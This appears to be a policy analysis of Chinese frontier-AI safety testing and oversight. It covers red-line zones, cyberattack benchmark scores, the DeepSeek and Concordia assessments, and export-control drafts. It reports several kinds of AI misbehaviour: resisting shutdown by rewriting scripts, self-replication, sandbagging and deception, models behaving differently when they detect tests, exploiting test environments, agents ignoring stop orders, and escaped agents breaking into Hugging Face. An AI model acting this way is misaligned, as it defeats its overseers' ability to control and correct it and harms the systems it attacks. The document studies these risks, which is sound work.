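The laboratory sets two thresholds for each danger. A red line marks an outcome that people should not tolerate. A yellow line is an early warning, drawn at a concrete scenario that could lead to that outcome. The two lines divide models into three zones:

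| Zone | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Green | Release the model as usual and keep monitoring it |
| Yellow | Strengthen the safeguards and control who can use the model |
| Red | Suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is low enough |

These rules are strict as written, and the red zone goes further than anything in the filing standard. But the laboratory is not a regulator, so it cannot order a developer to suspend anything.

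### No red zones in July 2025

The laboratory tested 18 models, of which eight were Chinese, nine American and one French. None of them crossed a red line.

| Risk | What the laboratory tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Breaking into servers; turning a weakness into a working attack | All green |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models in conversation | Most yellow |
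| Deception | Lying under pressure; doing badly in tests on purpose | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Self-replication | Copying itself, with its weights and software, to other machines | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to follow instructions | All green |
| Biology and chemistry | Hazardous knowledge, refusals and help with laboratory procedures | Yellow not ruled out for most |

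The laboratory also tested whether groups of AI agents would commit fraud together, but did not assign a zone for that.

The AI research test checked for hidden goals, and a model can be excellent at research without having any. A green result is therefore weak evidence about whether AI could speed up its own development, a danger listed in the latest national safety framework.

The result for biology and chemistry is the most worrying, although the laboratory put it cautiously. It could not show that most models were below the yellow line, and it said a firmer conclusion would need a closer study of how an attack might happen. Even so, it went further than CAICT, whose November 2025 report did not discuss biological or chemical weapons.

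Shanghai AI Lab also found that safety scores for cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion had gradually fallen among newer models. Every model was still in the green zone for cyberattacks, so the decline was a useful warning that a regulator looking only at the zones would have missed.

### Thirty-two places to break into

The second edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 newer models, eight Chinese and five American, but none from DeepSeek. Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, is a co-author.

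The most detailed results are for cyberattacks. In simpler tests, known as capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to find a hidden piece of text on a server. The models solved easy and medium challenges quickly but failed those that needed extended planning. They often succeeded on the first try or not at all, because they were bad at finding and correcting their own mistakes.

These challenges have a weakness as a test of real danger, because the attacker knows in advance that every target can be broken into. Liu and colleagues therefore expanded a harder test, PACEbench, to 32 isolated environments of four kinds:

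- 17 single servers, each with one known flaw
- 7 networks of several servers, most of which mix vulnerable servers with sound ones
- 5 networks in which the agent has to use one break-in to reach the next server
- 3 servers behind an up-to-date firewall of the kind that companies use

Each model had up to five attempts at each challenge. The total score gives a weight of 20 percent to the single servers, 30 percent to the mixed networks, 30 percent to the chained ones and 20 percent to the defended servers. Liu and colleagues published scores for ten of the 13 models:

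| Model | Developer | Single | Mixed | Chained | Defended | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.590 | 0.370 | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.335 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 0.410 | 0.370 | 0.067 | 0.333 | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-max | Alibaba | 0.350 | 0.260 | 0.133 | 0.000 | 0.190 |
| Doubao-seed-1.8 | ByteDance | 0.350 | 0.260 | 0.067 | 0.000 | 0.170 |
| GLM-4.7 | Zhipu | 0.410 | 0.210 | 0.067 | 0.000 | 0.166 |
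| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 0.470 | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.000 | 0.161 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | MiniMax | 0.350 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.333 | 0.153 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | ByteDance | 0.290 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.075 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 0.240 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.063 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.012 |

Claude's total, for example, is 0.2 × 0.590 + 0.3 × 0.370 + 0.3 × 0.133 + 0.2 × 0.333, or about 0.335.

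Two American models lead the ranking. Four Chinese models scored close to Gemini, and all six scored above Grok, which is also American.

The scores also conflict with the paper's text. Liu and colleagues write that no model beat any of the three firewalls, yet their table credits Claude, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax with beating one each. If the text is right, Claude's total falls to about 0.27, GPT-5.2's to 0.21 and MiniMax's to 0.09. Claude would still be first, but its lead over Qwen3-max would shrink from 0.145 to about 0.08. They also call Seed-OSS the weakest model, though two others have lower totals. The order at the top is fairly reliable, but the smaller differences in score mean little.

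The results are more informative when broken down by the four kinds of challenge. Agents that could exploit a flaw on a single server often wasted effort on secure ones when the network contained both. In the hardest network, no model completed the whole chain of attacks. Claude and Gemini broke into the first server but could not move on to the next, partly because they lost track of the overall goal.

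Five months after the report, OpenAI's models exceeded that limit by breaking into Hugging Face. A regulator still relying on the February results in July would have been badly out of date. Liu and colleagues had cited an estimate that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months, which is also the time between the laboratory's two reports.

### Placing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a zone

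The second edition's overview table describes the tests but does not assign zones. Readers can still apply the method to Claude's results if they assume that the yellow line for cyberattacks is the ability to complete an attack across a network of several servers.

1. The environment is a network that Claude can reach as an agent equipped with common security tools.
2. The threat source is a criminal with little skill, who names a target and leaves the rest to Claude.
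3. The capability needed is to find a weak server, break in, move to the next one and reach the target. Claude solved about ten of the 17 single-server challenges, but it got stuck after the first server in the hardest network.
4. Claude did not complete the attack, so it stays below the yellow line and in the green zone.
5. Its developer can release it as usual but should keep monitoring it.

The answer depends heavily on the second step. A skilled criminal could take over where Claude got stuck, so the same scores might justify a yellow zone. The answer also depends on where the testers draw the yellow line. If it were the ability to get past one modern firewall, Claude would be yellow according to the table but green according to the text.

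The zones are therefore less objective than they look. Anyone using them in regulation would have to define the threat source and the yellow line before testing, because otherwise a developer could dispute both after seeing its score.

### Persuasion, deception and escape

The second edition also contains new work on four other risks, including persuasion. In the persuasion tests, one model tried to change another's opinion, and the newer reasoning models were much more persuasive than older ones. A training method reduced the measured change in opinion by up to 62 percent without reducing the models' general capabilities. Testing models on each other is cheap and avoids manipulating people, but what persuades a model may not persuade a person.

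Liu and colleagues studied how extra training on flawed data affects a model's honesty. If only 1 to 5 percent of the examples were bad, the model could become dishonest on unrelated subjects. For instance, if a company trained a customer-service bot on old conversations that included a few misleading sales pitches, the bot might become less honest about other subjects.

China's filing standard lets a developer's training data pass the human check with up to 4 percent bad items, which is within that range. The comparison is loose because the standard covers illegal and unhealthy content, while the experiment used examples of bad behaviour. But the comparison suggests that a small share of bad data may matter more than the filing rules allow for.

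The new tests on AI research concern agents that change as they work. An agent might skip a safety check, finish faster and store the shortcut in its memory as a good method. It might also write a tool with a security hole and reuse it in later tasks. Liu and colleagues call this "mis-evolution". They found that reminding agents to be safe gave only superficial protection. They also watched an OpenClaw agent on the social network Moltbook and saw no clear sign that contact with other agents made it less safe.

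In the self-replication test, an agent with limited computing resources faced repeated threats of shutdown. The laboratory wanted to see whether the agent would copy itself to other machines to survive. This is one of the few Chinese tests that directly address the kind of escape Xi and the national framework have warned about.

### Ninety-four dimensions from Beijing

Researchers at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance think tests like Shanghai's are too narrow. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites the Shanghai report among existing evaluations and argues that these concentrate on known hazards and rely too much on older sets of questions.

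Eighteen of the paper's 21 authors also belong to the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so the findings can reach officials through few intermediaries. These affiliations do not make the paper a government assessment.

The benchmark has 94 risk dimensions in three layers. The fundamental layer covers familiar problems such as privacy, hate speech and help with crime, along with basic failures of control. The extended layer covers robots, scientific research, manipulation, the environment, and catastrophic and existential risks. The industrial layer applies the tests to eight fields, including medicine, finance and government.

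Thirty of the 94 dimensions concern ordinary harmful content. This breadth is useful to a hospital or a bank, but it makes a model's overall rank a poor measure of whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe. A model could improve its rank by giving better answers about privacy without becoming any safer in a biology laboratory.

Tong and colleagues tested 22 models, ranked 18 of them overall, and used five methods of attacking their safeguards. The main results were:

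- Anthropic's Claude models were the safest overall, with the DeepSeek and GPT models level or close behind.
- Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama models varied more when testers attacked them.
- Llama models that had looked safe on direct requests produced harmful answers several times as often under attack, and in some cases the increase was far larger.
- Claude's rate of harmful answers sometimes fell under attack.

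Nearly all the models did well on ordinary content and the industrial tests, but much worse on autonomous behaviour, science, robots, social manipulation and existential risks. Agents sometimes fixated on a goal and ignored people who told them to stop, and in games some models deceived other players without being asked to. Ordinary scientific questions could also draw out restricted knowledge. Tong and colleagues think developers have trained models to avoid suspicious words more than to understand the consequences of an action, which would explain why the models did so much better in the older categories.

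They also compare DeepSeek-V3.2 with Speciale, a version that DeepSeek tuned for long reasoning. Speciale was less safe on several measures, which they treat as evidence that better reasoning can make a model less safe. One pair of models is weak evidence for such a general claim, and their own results include a counterexample, Gemini 3 Flash, which resisted attacks much better than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. Speciale may instead be less safe because DeepSeek put less effort into its safeguards.

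### A monitor that reports every quarter

Both laboratories published large reports, but a government that wants early warning needs frequent ones. Concordia AI built its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform for this purpose. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the platform tracks models from 15 leading developers in China and abroad, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It was the first platform in China to focus on catastrophic risks, and it covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control.

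The platform turns test results into risk indices so readers can track changes between quarters. When Concordia AI released its report for the first quarter of 2026, it said that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. A single average would have hidden this difference. The two problems need different remedies, because making a model refuse more requests from criminals does not necessarily make it less likely to resist being switched off.

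In August 2026, Concordia AI announced that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, so changes in the tests or the scoring may account for part of the rise. But a large rise would also be consistent with that summer's accidents, in which models from American and Chinese developers got out of their test environments.

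Concordia AI is independent of the government, so a foreign reader has less reason to suspect that an official approved its results. But it wrote the risk framework with the state-backed Shanghai laboratory, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than if they had worked separately.

### DeepSeek commissions a test

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, published on 26 November 2026, contains the most recent Chinese results on a single model. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment for a fee agreed in advance but could not review or change the findings. Concordia AI compared the model with its predecessor and with GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

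Chinese developers rarely publish such results by launch. In a count reported by China Economic Review, they had done so for only nine of 857 releases.

DeepSeek's model had less dangerous capabilities than the best closed models and the best open-weight models in all five areas tested: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. It could help a user find and exploit security flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. On some biology tests, it beat baseline scores set by human experts or other people, and it might help with laboratory problems or interpreting DNA and protein sequences.

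The model's safeguards were a bigger concern. Its safety scores were roughly 40 to 65 points lower, out of 100, when testers adapted their attacks to its answers than when they made ordinary requests. Extra guardrails around the model raised its scores under attack by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology, but these guardrails do not protect downloaded copies.

The model also rewrote shutdown scripts in 40 percent of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12 percent with them. A Chinese organisation reported these results for a named Chinese model two months after the national safety framework had described the same behaviour in unnamed models.

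Concordia AI found that the model often recognised the shutdown test as a test. The model may have behaved better because it detected that it was being watched, or it may have interfered more readily because it treated the shutdown as part of a game. The 40 percent figure is therefore a reason to test further, but a poor estimate of how often the model would resist a real shutdown.

Concordia AI tested the model through its programming interface, as an ordinary customer would use it, and did not examine its internals. Testing a retrained copy would give a better idea of the worst case.

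### Why Claude comes first on two opposite lists

Claude was the most capable attacker in the Shanghai tests and belonged to the model family ranked safest in the Beijing tests. These results are compatible because a model can be good at hacking and still behave safely. Shanghai's researchers told the model to break into practice servers and counted its successes, while Beijing's researchers mostly looked at whether models behaved safely and refused harmful requests.

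DeepSeek's models did well in Beijing's ranking but looked weak under attack in Concordia AI's assessment. The two tests covered different versions, and Concordia AI also tested the model without guardrails and used attackers who adapted to it. DeepSeek may have improved its models between the two tests without making them safe against a determined attacker.

The three organisations therefore disagree mostly because they chose to test different things. They show little sign of favouring Chinese products. An American model family ranked first for safety in the Beijing tests, and although the Shanghai testers rated American models as the best attackers, a developer could see that as recognition of the models' capability.

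Both Shanghai reports tested Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models, although Anthropic also sold a larger model, Opus, at the time. The Alibaba model in the second report was the company's flagship, so the comparison may have understated how far ahead the best American models were.

Unequal access to the models could explain some of the remaining differences. Chinese researchers can download and change an open-weight model, but they can only send requests to a closed American one. If the closed model refuses to attack a practice server, it gets a low score that doesn't measure its ability. Grok 4's total of 0.012 looks suspiciously low because the model was strong in other respects. It may have refused, or worked badly with the software that Liu and colleagues used to turn every model into an agent.

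Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek included a search of the test records for refusals, signs that the model had identified the task as a test, and shortcuts that would distort the score. It found that the model sometimes looked for the answers or tried to exploit the test environment. Such checks make comparisons between two countries' models much more credible, though they cannot help with unreleased models.

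### From a red zone to an order

The organisations publish these results, so officials can learn of them without a confidential channel. Zhou's post at TC260 provides the most direct route to officials, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences can also advise the government. Some of the laboratories' concerns clearly overlap with the government's. Concordia AI reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and to the risks of combining AI with biology, which the laboratories had been testing for more than a year. But officials could have taken those concerns from foreign companies or from Xi's speech, so the overlap does not show that the test results persuaded them.

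If the Shanghai laboratory placed a Chinese model in the red zone, its framework would call for the developer to suspend work. But the framework has no legal force, and the result alone would not trigger the filing rules or the incident measures, so CAC would have to decide for itself to act.

The testing might also come too late, because the Shanghai laboratory selected models that were already available. If the number 0813 in the name of DeepSeek's model is its release date, more than three months passed before Concordia AI published its assessment. A regulator can still order a company to withdraw a chatbot at that point, but it cannot recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

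## What Beijing learns about Chinese developers outside the filing system

Officials can ask a Chinese developer about its model directly, without waiting for a filing or a published test. Article 19 of the Interim Measures, the 2023 rules behind the filing procedure, requires providers to cooperate with inspections. If inspectors ask, a provider must explain where its training data came from, how much there is, how people labelled it and how the algorithms work. The National Intelligence Law is broader and requires all organisations and citizens to support intelligence work.

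With these powers the state could find out almost anything about DeepSeek or Alibaba, but it is much harder to show that it does. There is no public example of inspectors using Article 19 to ask whether a model can break into computers or help make a weapon. Requests from the intelligence service would be secret in any case. For the other routes, the evidence is uneven:

| Route | What officials could learn | Evidence that they learn it |
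|---|---|---|
| Meetings called by ministries | Model sizes, release plans, unreleased models | Good that the meetings took place, fair on what companies disclosed |
| Export registration | Who receives a technology, where and for what purpose | Good for the duty to register, fair for its use |
| State shareholdings and funding | Strategy and spending | Good for the stakes, weak for technical information |
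| Party organisations in companies | Staffing and management decisions | Weak |
| State-supplied computing power | Number of chips used and for how long | Weak |
| Limits on staff travel | Researchers' trips and foreign contacts | Fair for the trips, weak for facts about models |

### Talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai

In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had talked to major technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The talks also covered models the companies had not yet released, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The Financial Times reported that the Ministry of Commerce was consulting AI and chip companies about export controls, as summarised in TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip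 Technology* (2026).

The mention of unreleased models matters because the filing procedure does not cover them. Officials who discuss restricting such a model almost certainly learn at least that it exists. However, the talks were about who might use the models abroad, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that companies handed over test results.

Official sources later confirmed that consultations had taken place. When the Ministry of Commerce published its draft export controls in October, it told journalists that it had heard the views of the main companies and had research institutes and industry bodies assess the plan. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, reported that officials had begun preparing the draft in the first half of the year. Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, two lawyers from the Beijing firm Dacheng who had taken part in the discussions,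 told the account that some of the technical criteria for AI had kept changing over several months to keep up with the industry, and that the published draft reflected many of the companies' suggestions.

This is the best available evidence that technical information reaches officials through meetings. Keeping the criteria current would have been difficult without input from the people who build the models. But companies had a reason to be selective about what they shared. A developer planning a model with 1.8 trillion parameters would want the limit set at 2 trillion, and officials who have not examined the model cannot easily tell whether the developer's technical arguments are sincere.

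The information went to the Ministry of Commerce, which regulates trade and does not normally test or supervise models. The ministry worked with the science ministry and the industry's regulators on the draft, so some of what it heard probably reached MIIT. Whether any of it reached the CAC officials who handle filings is not public.

### The draft export list of 16 October

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The Ministry of Commerce and the science ministry jointly proposed adding 40 technologies to it (商务部, 2026). Twenty-three concern AI and cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The others are in biomedicine and solar power.

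The examples below come from the ministry's answers, Yuyuan Tantian and Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). "Core data" and "important data" are the two most sensitive classes of data in Chinese law.

| Technology | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| AI that writes malicious code and keeps altering it | Ban |
| Large models trained on core data | Ban |
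| Agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Ban |
| AI that helps find software vulnerabilities | Licence |
| Large models trained on important data, whatever their size | Licence |
| Other agents above a set level of performance | Licence |
| Very large or highly ranked models | Licence |

For the last group, EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) gives three criteria, any one of which is apparently enough:

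- training that took 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a place in the world's top ten in certain assessments of performance, use or efficiency

The first two criteria catch different models. A common way to estimate training compute is to multiply six by the number of parameters a model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) and by the number of tokens in its training data. Suppose a model has 2.5 trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion of them for each token, a design known as mixture of experts. If its developer trains it on 40 trillion tokens, the total is 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10¹³), or 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is about an eighth of the compute limit, but the model still needs a licence because of its size.

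The third criterion is vaguer because the draft does not specify which rankings count. A model could also drop out of the top ten without changing, if a competitor releases a better one.

These criteria improve on the filing standard, which does not cover training compute. The list also includes two dangerous capabilities, writing malicious code and finding vulnerabilities. A company that registers a product under either heading tells the ministry that the product has that capability. It is less clear what happens when a general-purpose model has the same capabilities but its developer sells it as an office assistant.

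### Open weights and online services

Most AI technology would remain free to export. Xinhua reported that the ministry's main test is whether a restricted technology moves out of China. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers would therefore count as an export. A company that runs the model abroad on its own cloud could get an automatic licence, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

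Open-weight models would get similarly lenient treatment. *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), a report in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, says that models whose weights are already public would be outside the controls, and new releases would qualify for an automatic licence. The ministry promises that a company could export almost as soon as it reported.

The automatic licence would still be useful for monitoring. The filing standards do not cover the publication of weights. Under the draft, the Ministry of Commerce would at least receive notice of new releases that met the criteria, but it would have almost no time to examine them.

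Online services are exempt. A Chinese company could offer a restricted model to foreigners through a programming interface, an app, a website or subscription software, and the ministry would not count this as exporting technology because the weights would stay on the company's servers. Lightweight versions that run on a user's own device are exempt too. Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura told Reuters that Beijing prefers to keep intellectual property and research at home while companies sell access abroad. The draft fits that preference and would help keep valuable technology in China. But it is a poor way to find out what the technology can do, because it exempts online access, through which a model can help a foreign criminal just as much as it could on the criminal's own computer.

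### What DeepSeek and MiniMax registered

The licensing requirement will start only when the ministries adopt the new catalogue. Until then, companies must register exports of the listed technologies. This duty took effect on 16 October, the day of the announcement, and covers deals already under way. It applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it for use there or comes under foreign control.

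商务部 lists the main information that companies have to enter:

- basic details of the exporter and the recipient
- the country or region of destination
- the technology and its intended use
- the expected value of the deal

If a developer licensed a model with 2.5 trillion parameters to a bank in Singapore for fraud detection, the ministry would learn the names of both companies, the purpose and the price. It could also infer that the developer believes the model meets one of the criteria. It would not learn from these entries whether the model can write a computer worm or behaves differently when it detects a test. The full registration form may require more technical detail, but the announcement does not list test results among the main items.

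The exporter also decides for itself whether it has to register. A developer that underestimated its training compute, or chose a ranking in which its model came eleventh, could conclude that it did not have to register. The ministry would then need another source to discover the mistake.

Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered and then released models openly and licensed them for use abroad. It did not name the models. The post appeared within a week of the announcement, so officials would have had little time to study whatever the companies submitted.

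*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (Stan, 2026) quotes an English translation saying that the companies "obtained" open-source and overseas licensing rights. The Chinese text is weaker. It describes the companies completing a formality and then going ahead, and does not mention an official decision to approve anything.

The evidence for the two registrations is also thin. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions, and Stan's outlet, The Next Web, did not independently verify the post. Yuyuan Tantian was trying to reassure readers who feared that China was stopping AI exports, so it had a strong reason to present the procedure as easy. The claim is still plausible, because both companies could easily have contradicted it.

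Comments on the draft closed on 15 November. The ministries had apparently not published a final catalogue by early December. If that is right, companies still have to register. A gap of a few weeks is normal. The ministries proposed controls on battery technology in January 2025 and did not adopt them until July.

Officials may learn more from the companies' questions during this period than from the form. According to EconoTimes, Reuters reported that researchers at major Chinese laboratories wanted to know whether the rules covered training or running models on foreign-owned servers abroad. Anyone who asks the ministry that question gives it a strong hint about where their company gets its computing power.

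### Shareholders, party members and rented chips

State investors have a more permanent presence in some companies. In 2021 a state-owned firm backed partly by a CAC fund bought 1 percent of an important ByteDance subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. The subsidiary held licences for ByteDance's video and news apps, so the stake probably had more to do with online content than with frontier models. A director can ask for documents that an ordinary shareholder does not see, but there is no public sign that the state's appointee has asked about dangerous capabilities.

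Funds owned by the city governments of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Z.ai in 2025. City governments mostly want returns, jobs and a local technology industry. They would expect to hear about sales and spending, and perhaps about the next model's launch date, but they have little reason to request cyberattack test results and few people who could interpret them. DeepSeek depends less on public money. Stan mentions reports that it raised $15 billion in October 2026 from the technology company Tencent and the battery maker CATL.

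The Communist Party's constitution calls for a party organisation wherever at least three members work, and the Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for its activities. A large developer will almost certainly have one. Its members may include engineers who know about a worrying test result, and they could report it to higher party bodies without going through management. Whether this has ever happened at an AI company is unknown. The members might equally be personnel managers who arrange study sessions and have never seen an unreleased model.

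State-supplied computing power could give officials firmer evidence. Local governments subsidise computing for AI companies and support public data centres, whose operators know how many chips a customer uses and for how long. An official could work out the total computation from the bill without the developer's help. For example, if a developer rents 10,000 chips for 60 days (about 5.2 million seconds) and each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the total is roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or a fifth of the limit in the export draft.

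There is no evidence that anyone collects such bills to look for frontier models. The method would also miss Alibaba and the other largest developers, which have their own data centres. A developer that trained a model on foreign servers would leave no record at a Chinese public data centre either.

The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Those who went anyway were told to report their plans beforehand and brief officials on their return. If officials enforce these instructions, they learn whom Chinese researchers meet and what the researchers hear abroad. Officials may also learn something about the researchers' own work, but the instructions seem mainly meant to stop secrets from leaving the country.

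### What may escape notice

Published safety results would help every part of the state, including bodies that never see a filing, but Chinese developers publish few. SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, counted 857 Chinese releases, of which 31 had safety results and nine had them by launch. According to China Economic Review, the count covers nine leading companies up to 15 September 2026, and SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models. The remaining 13 presumably came with some statement about safety but no result that SemiAnalysis could match to the model.

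Companies must have tested some of the other models privately, at least for the filing procedure. The count is therefore a poor guide to what the developers know, or to what CAC knows about political content. It better reflects the position of an analyst at another ministry, who would have to rely on colleagues at CAC, CAICT's anonymous results or a direct request to the company.

British testers, not a Chinese body, disclosed that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had left its test environment. The Straits Times mentioned the episode in September 2026.

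Yuyuan Tantian is more hopeful about what the state could find out for itself. It argues that training a leading model may take tens of thousands of chips but testing one takes far fewer, so research institutes and even government departments can look for dangers without being able to build the model. Open weights make this easier still. The argument is sound for models that testers can obtain, and the work of the state-backed laboratories supports it. But nobody outside a company can download its unreleased models, and China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, an idea Anthropic has advocated.

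The exemptions also leave a gap between the two procedures. A Chinese company could sell access to its strongest model only to foreign customers, through an API. The filing rules exempt such a service, and the export controls would not apply because the weights would stay in China. CAC and the Ministry of Commerce could both follow their rules and still receive no document about the model. To learn what the model could do, an official would have to know it existed and summon the company.

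## How Beijing follows foreign developers it cannot inspect

Chinese officials cannot summon Anthropic or OpenAI. Neither company offers its models to the public in mainland China, so neither files assessments with CAC, and an accident on their American servers falls outside China's reporting rules. To follow the companies, the Chinese state depends on what they publish, what other people find out about them, what spies can obtain and what the US government chooses to say.

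| Source | What officials can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | New methods and known flaws in models | Leading companies keep their most valuable methods secret |
| System cards and risk reports | Test results, safeguards and failures | The developer decides what to test and what to leave out |
| Foreign evaluators | Findings from testers with closer access than Chinese ones have | Evaluators may have to keep details confidential |
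| The press | Accidents and plans that companies did not announce | Often secondhand and short on technical detail |
| Intelligence | Potentially anything, including unreleased models | Outsiders cannot tell what it yields |
| Talks between governments | Warnings and testing methods | Each government decides what to share |

Developers publish a system card with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. In a risk report, they go further and make a case for how likely their models are to cause severe harm.

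### What Anthropic told everyone about Mythos

Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, after a configuration error had exposed a draft blog post about it. Using the Financial Times and Anthropic's statements, the state-run newspaper Global Times reported to Chinese readers that month that the model could find and confirm unknown flaws in the main operating systems and browsers. The model had reportedly found thousands of serious flaws, some unnoticed for 10 or 20 years. Anthropic also discussed using it to reverse-engineer closed software and to turn known but unpatched flaws into working attacks.

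An official who read only this article would have known what kind of attack to prepare for and which software was exposed. Checking the claims was harder, because Anthropic had restricted the model to selected partners. Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and others received it through a defensive programme called Project Glasswing, according to IAPP's *New AI model sparks alarm as governments brace for AI-driven cyberattacks*. But engineers without access to the model can still partly check the claims. When a software maker repairs a flaw, they can compare the program before and after the repair and judge how serious the flaw was. If the maker credits Mythos with finding the flaw, the comparison provides some independent evidence of what the model can do.

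Officials also have to decide how far to trust a company that profits from its model's reputation. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) pointed out that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without models like Mythos, and that the security firm Aisle claimed to have beaten Mythos in several tests. Some Chinese readers also suspect political motives. According to a headline in The Straits Times, Global Times attacked Anthropic's calls to slow AI development as a "Cold War" tactic. A reader who takes that view could easily dismiss a sound warning.

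### Seventy years of reading foreign science

China has collected foreign research systematically since 1956, when it founded what is now the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, under the science ministry. *China's STI Operations* (2021), by William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes this system of "science and technology intelligence" (STI). Specialists gather foreign papers, patents and conference proceedings, translate or summarise them, and pass them to the officials and laboratories that can use them. Hannas and Chang argue that China turns to open sources first, while American agencies tend to treat them as a supplement to secret ones.

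The Chinese word *qingbao* (情报) means both "information" and "intelligence", so Chinese distinguishes a library service from an intelligence service less sharply than English does. In a 1991 handbook on defence technology, Huo Zhongwen and Wang Zongxiao estimated that open sources could meet about 80 percent of intelligence needs. The share may be lower for frontier AI today, because the leading companies now publish little about how they train their models.

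Other institutes read foreign material for their own superiors, as CAICT does for the industry ministry. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security (MSS), follows foreign politics and technology. In June 2026 Li Yan, who directs its president's office, published an article about Mythos, *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*. It starts from Anthropic's public disclosure in April and warns that the concentration of power in a few technology giants may intensify geopolitical competition.

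China built this system mainly to help its own research and industry catch up, so a specialist looking for a better way to train a model may well skip the pages on how the model deceived its testers. Someone does read them, because the national safety framework of September 2026 describes such behaviour in some detail. In the United States, CSET does similar work on Chinese documents, and its translations of Chinese laws and standards are among the main ways Americans learn about them.

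### Testing models that are closed to Chinese users

Reading a system card is a poor substitute for testing the model, but OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict access from China. OpenAI cut off access to its API from mainland China in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban to companies more than half owned by firms from China or other countries it does not serve, wherever those companies are based.

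The bans have not stopped Chinese researchers from testing American models. The Shanghai AI Laboratory ran cyberattack tests on Claude and GPT models, and Concordia AI included GPT-5.6 Sol in its assessment of DeepSeek. They could have gone through an overseas cloud service, a foreign partner or a reseller. But a tester with borrowed access works under several handicaps:

- The company can close the account in the middle of a long experiment.
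- The strongest models are out of reach if, like Mythos at first, they go only to selected partners.
- A reseller might supply a cheaper or older model under the name of the one the tester ordered.
- The public version may refuse dangerous tasks that a less restricted version would complete.

Refusals by AI models hamper even legitimate users. When escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the platform used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, to analyse the intrusion. The Straits Times reported that tightly restricted American models were less useful for this work.

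The Chinese state also discourages some of this use. State Security Minister Chen Yixin has warned against processing sensitive information with foreign AI products. To test the danger to China realistically, a tester might ask Claude to find flaws in a Chinese power station's software, but that would mean sending the software to an American company. Testing on invented targets is the safest alternative, but the results are less reliable.

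Anthropic's ban may also explain the "backdoor" that the industry ministry reported in Claude Code in July, because the company would need data on users' location and identity to enforce the ban. If so, the ministry's notice and the ban are part of the same conflict over who may use the product.

Determined users still get access to American models. Days before Chen's warning, Anthropic published a threat report about a Chinese-speaking group that had used Claude for an "autonomous vulnerability research program". *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) adds that Anthropic identified two of the group's operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan, and that the group found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Beijing could therefore learn from an American company's public report what people at a Chinese university were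 doing with its model.

### The dispute over copied models

American companies tightened access to their models partly because they believe Chinese rivals copy them through distillation. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to reproduce the answers. The new model gains some of the stronger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. Developers often distill their own models, for instance to make a small version for phones, but American companies object to competitors distilling their models without permission.

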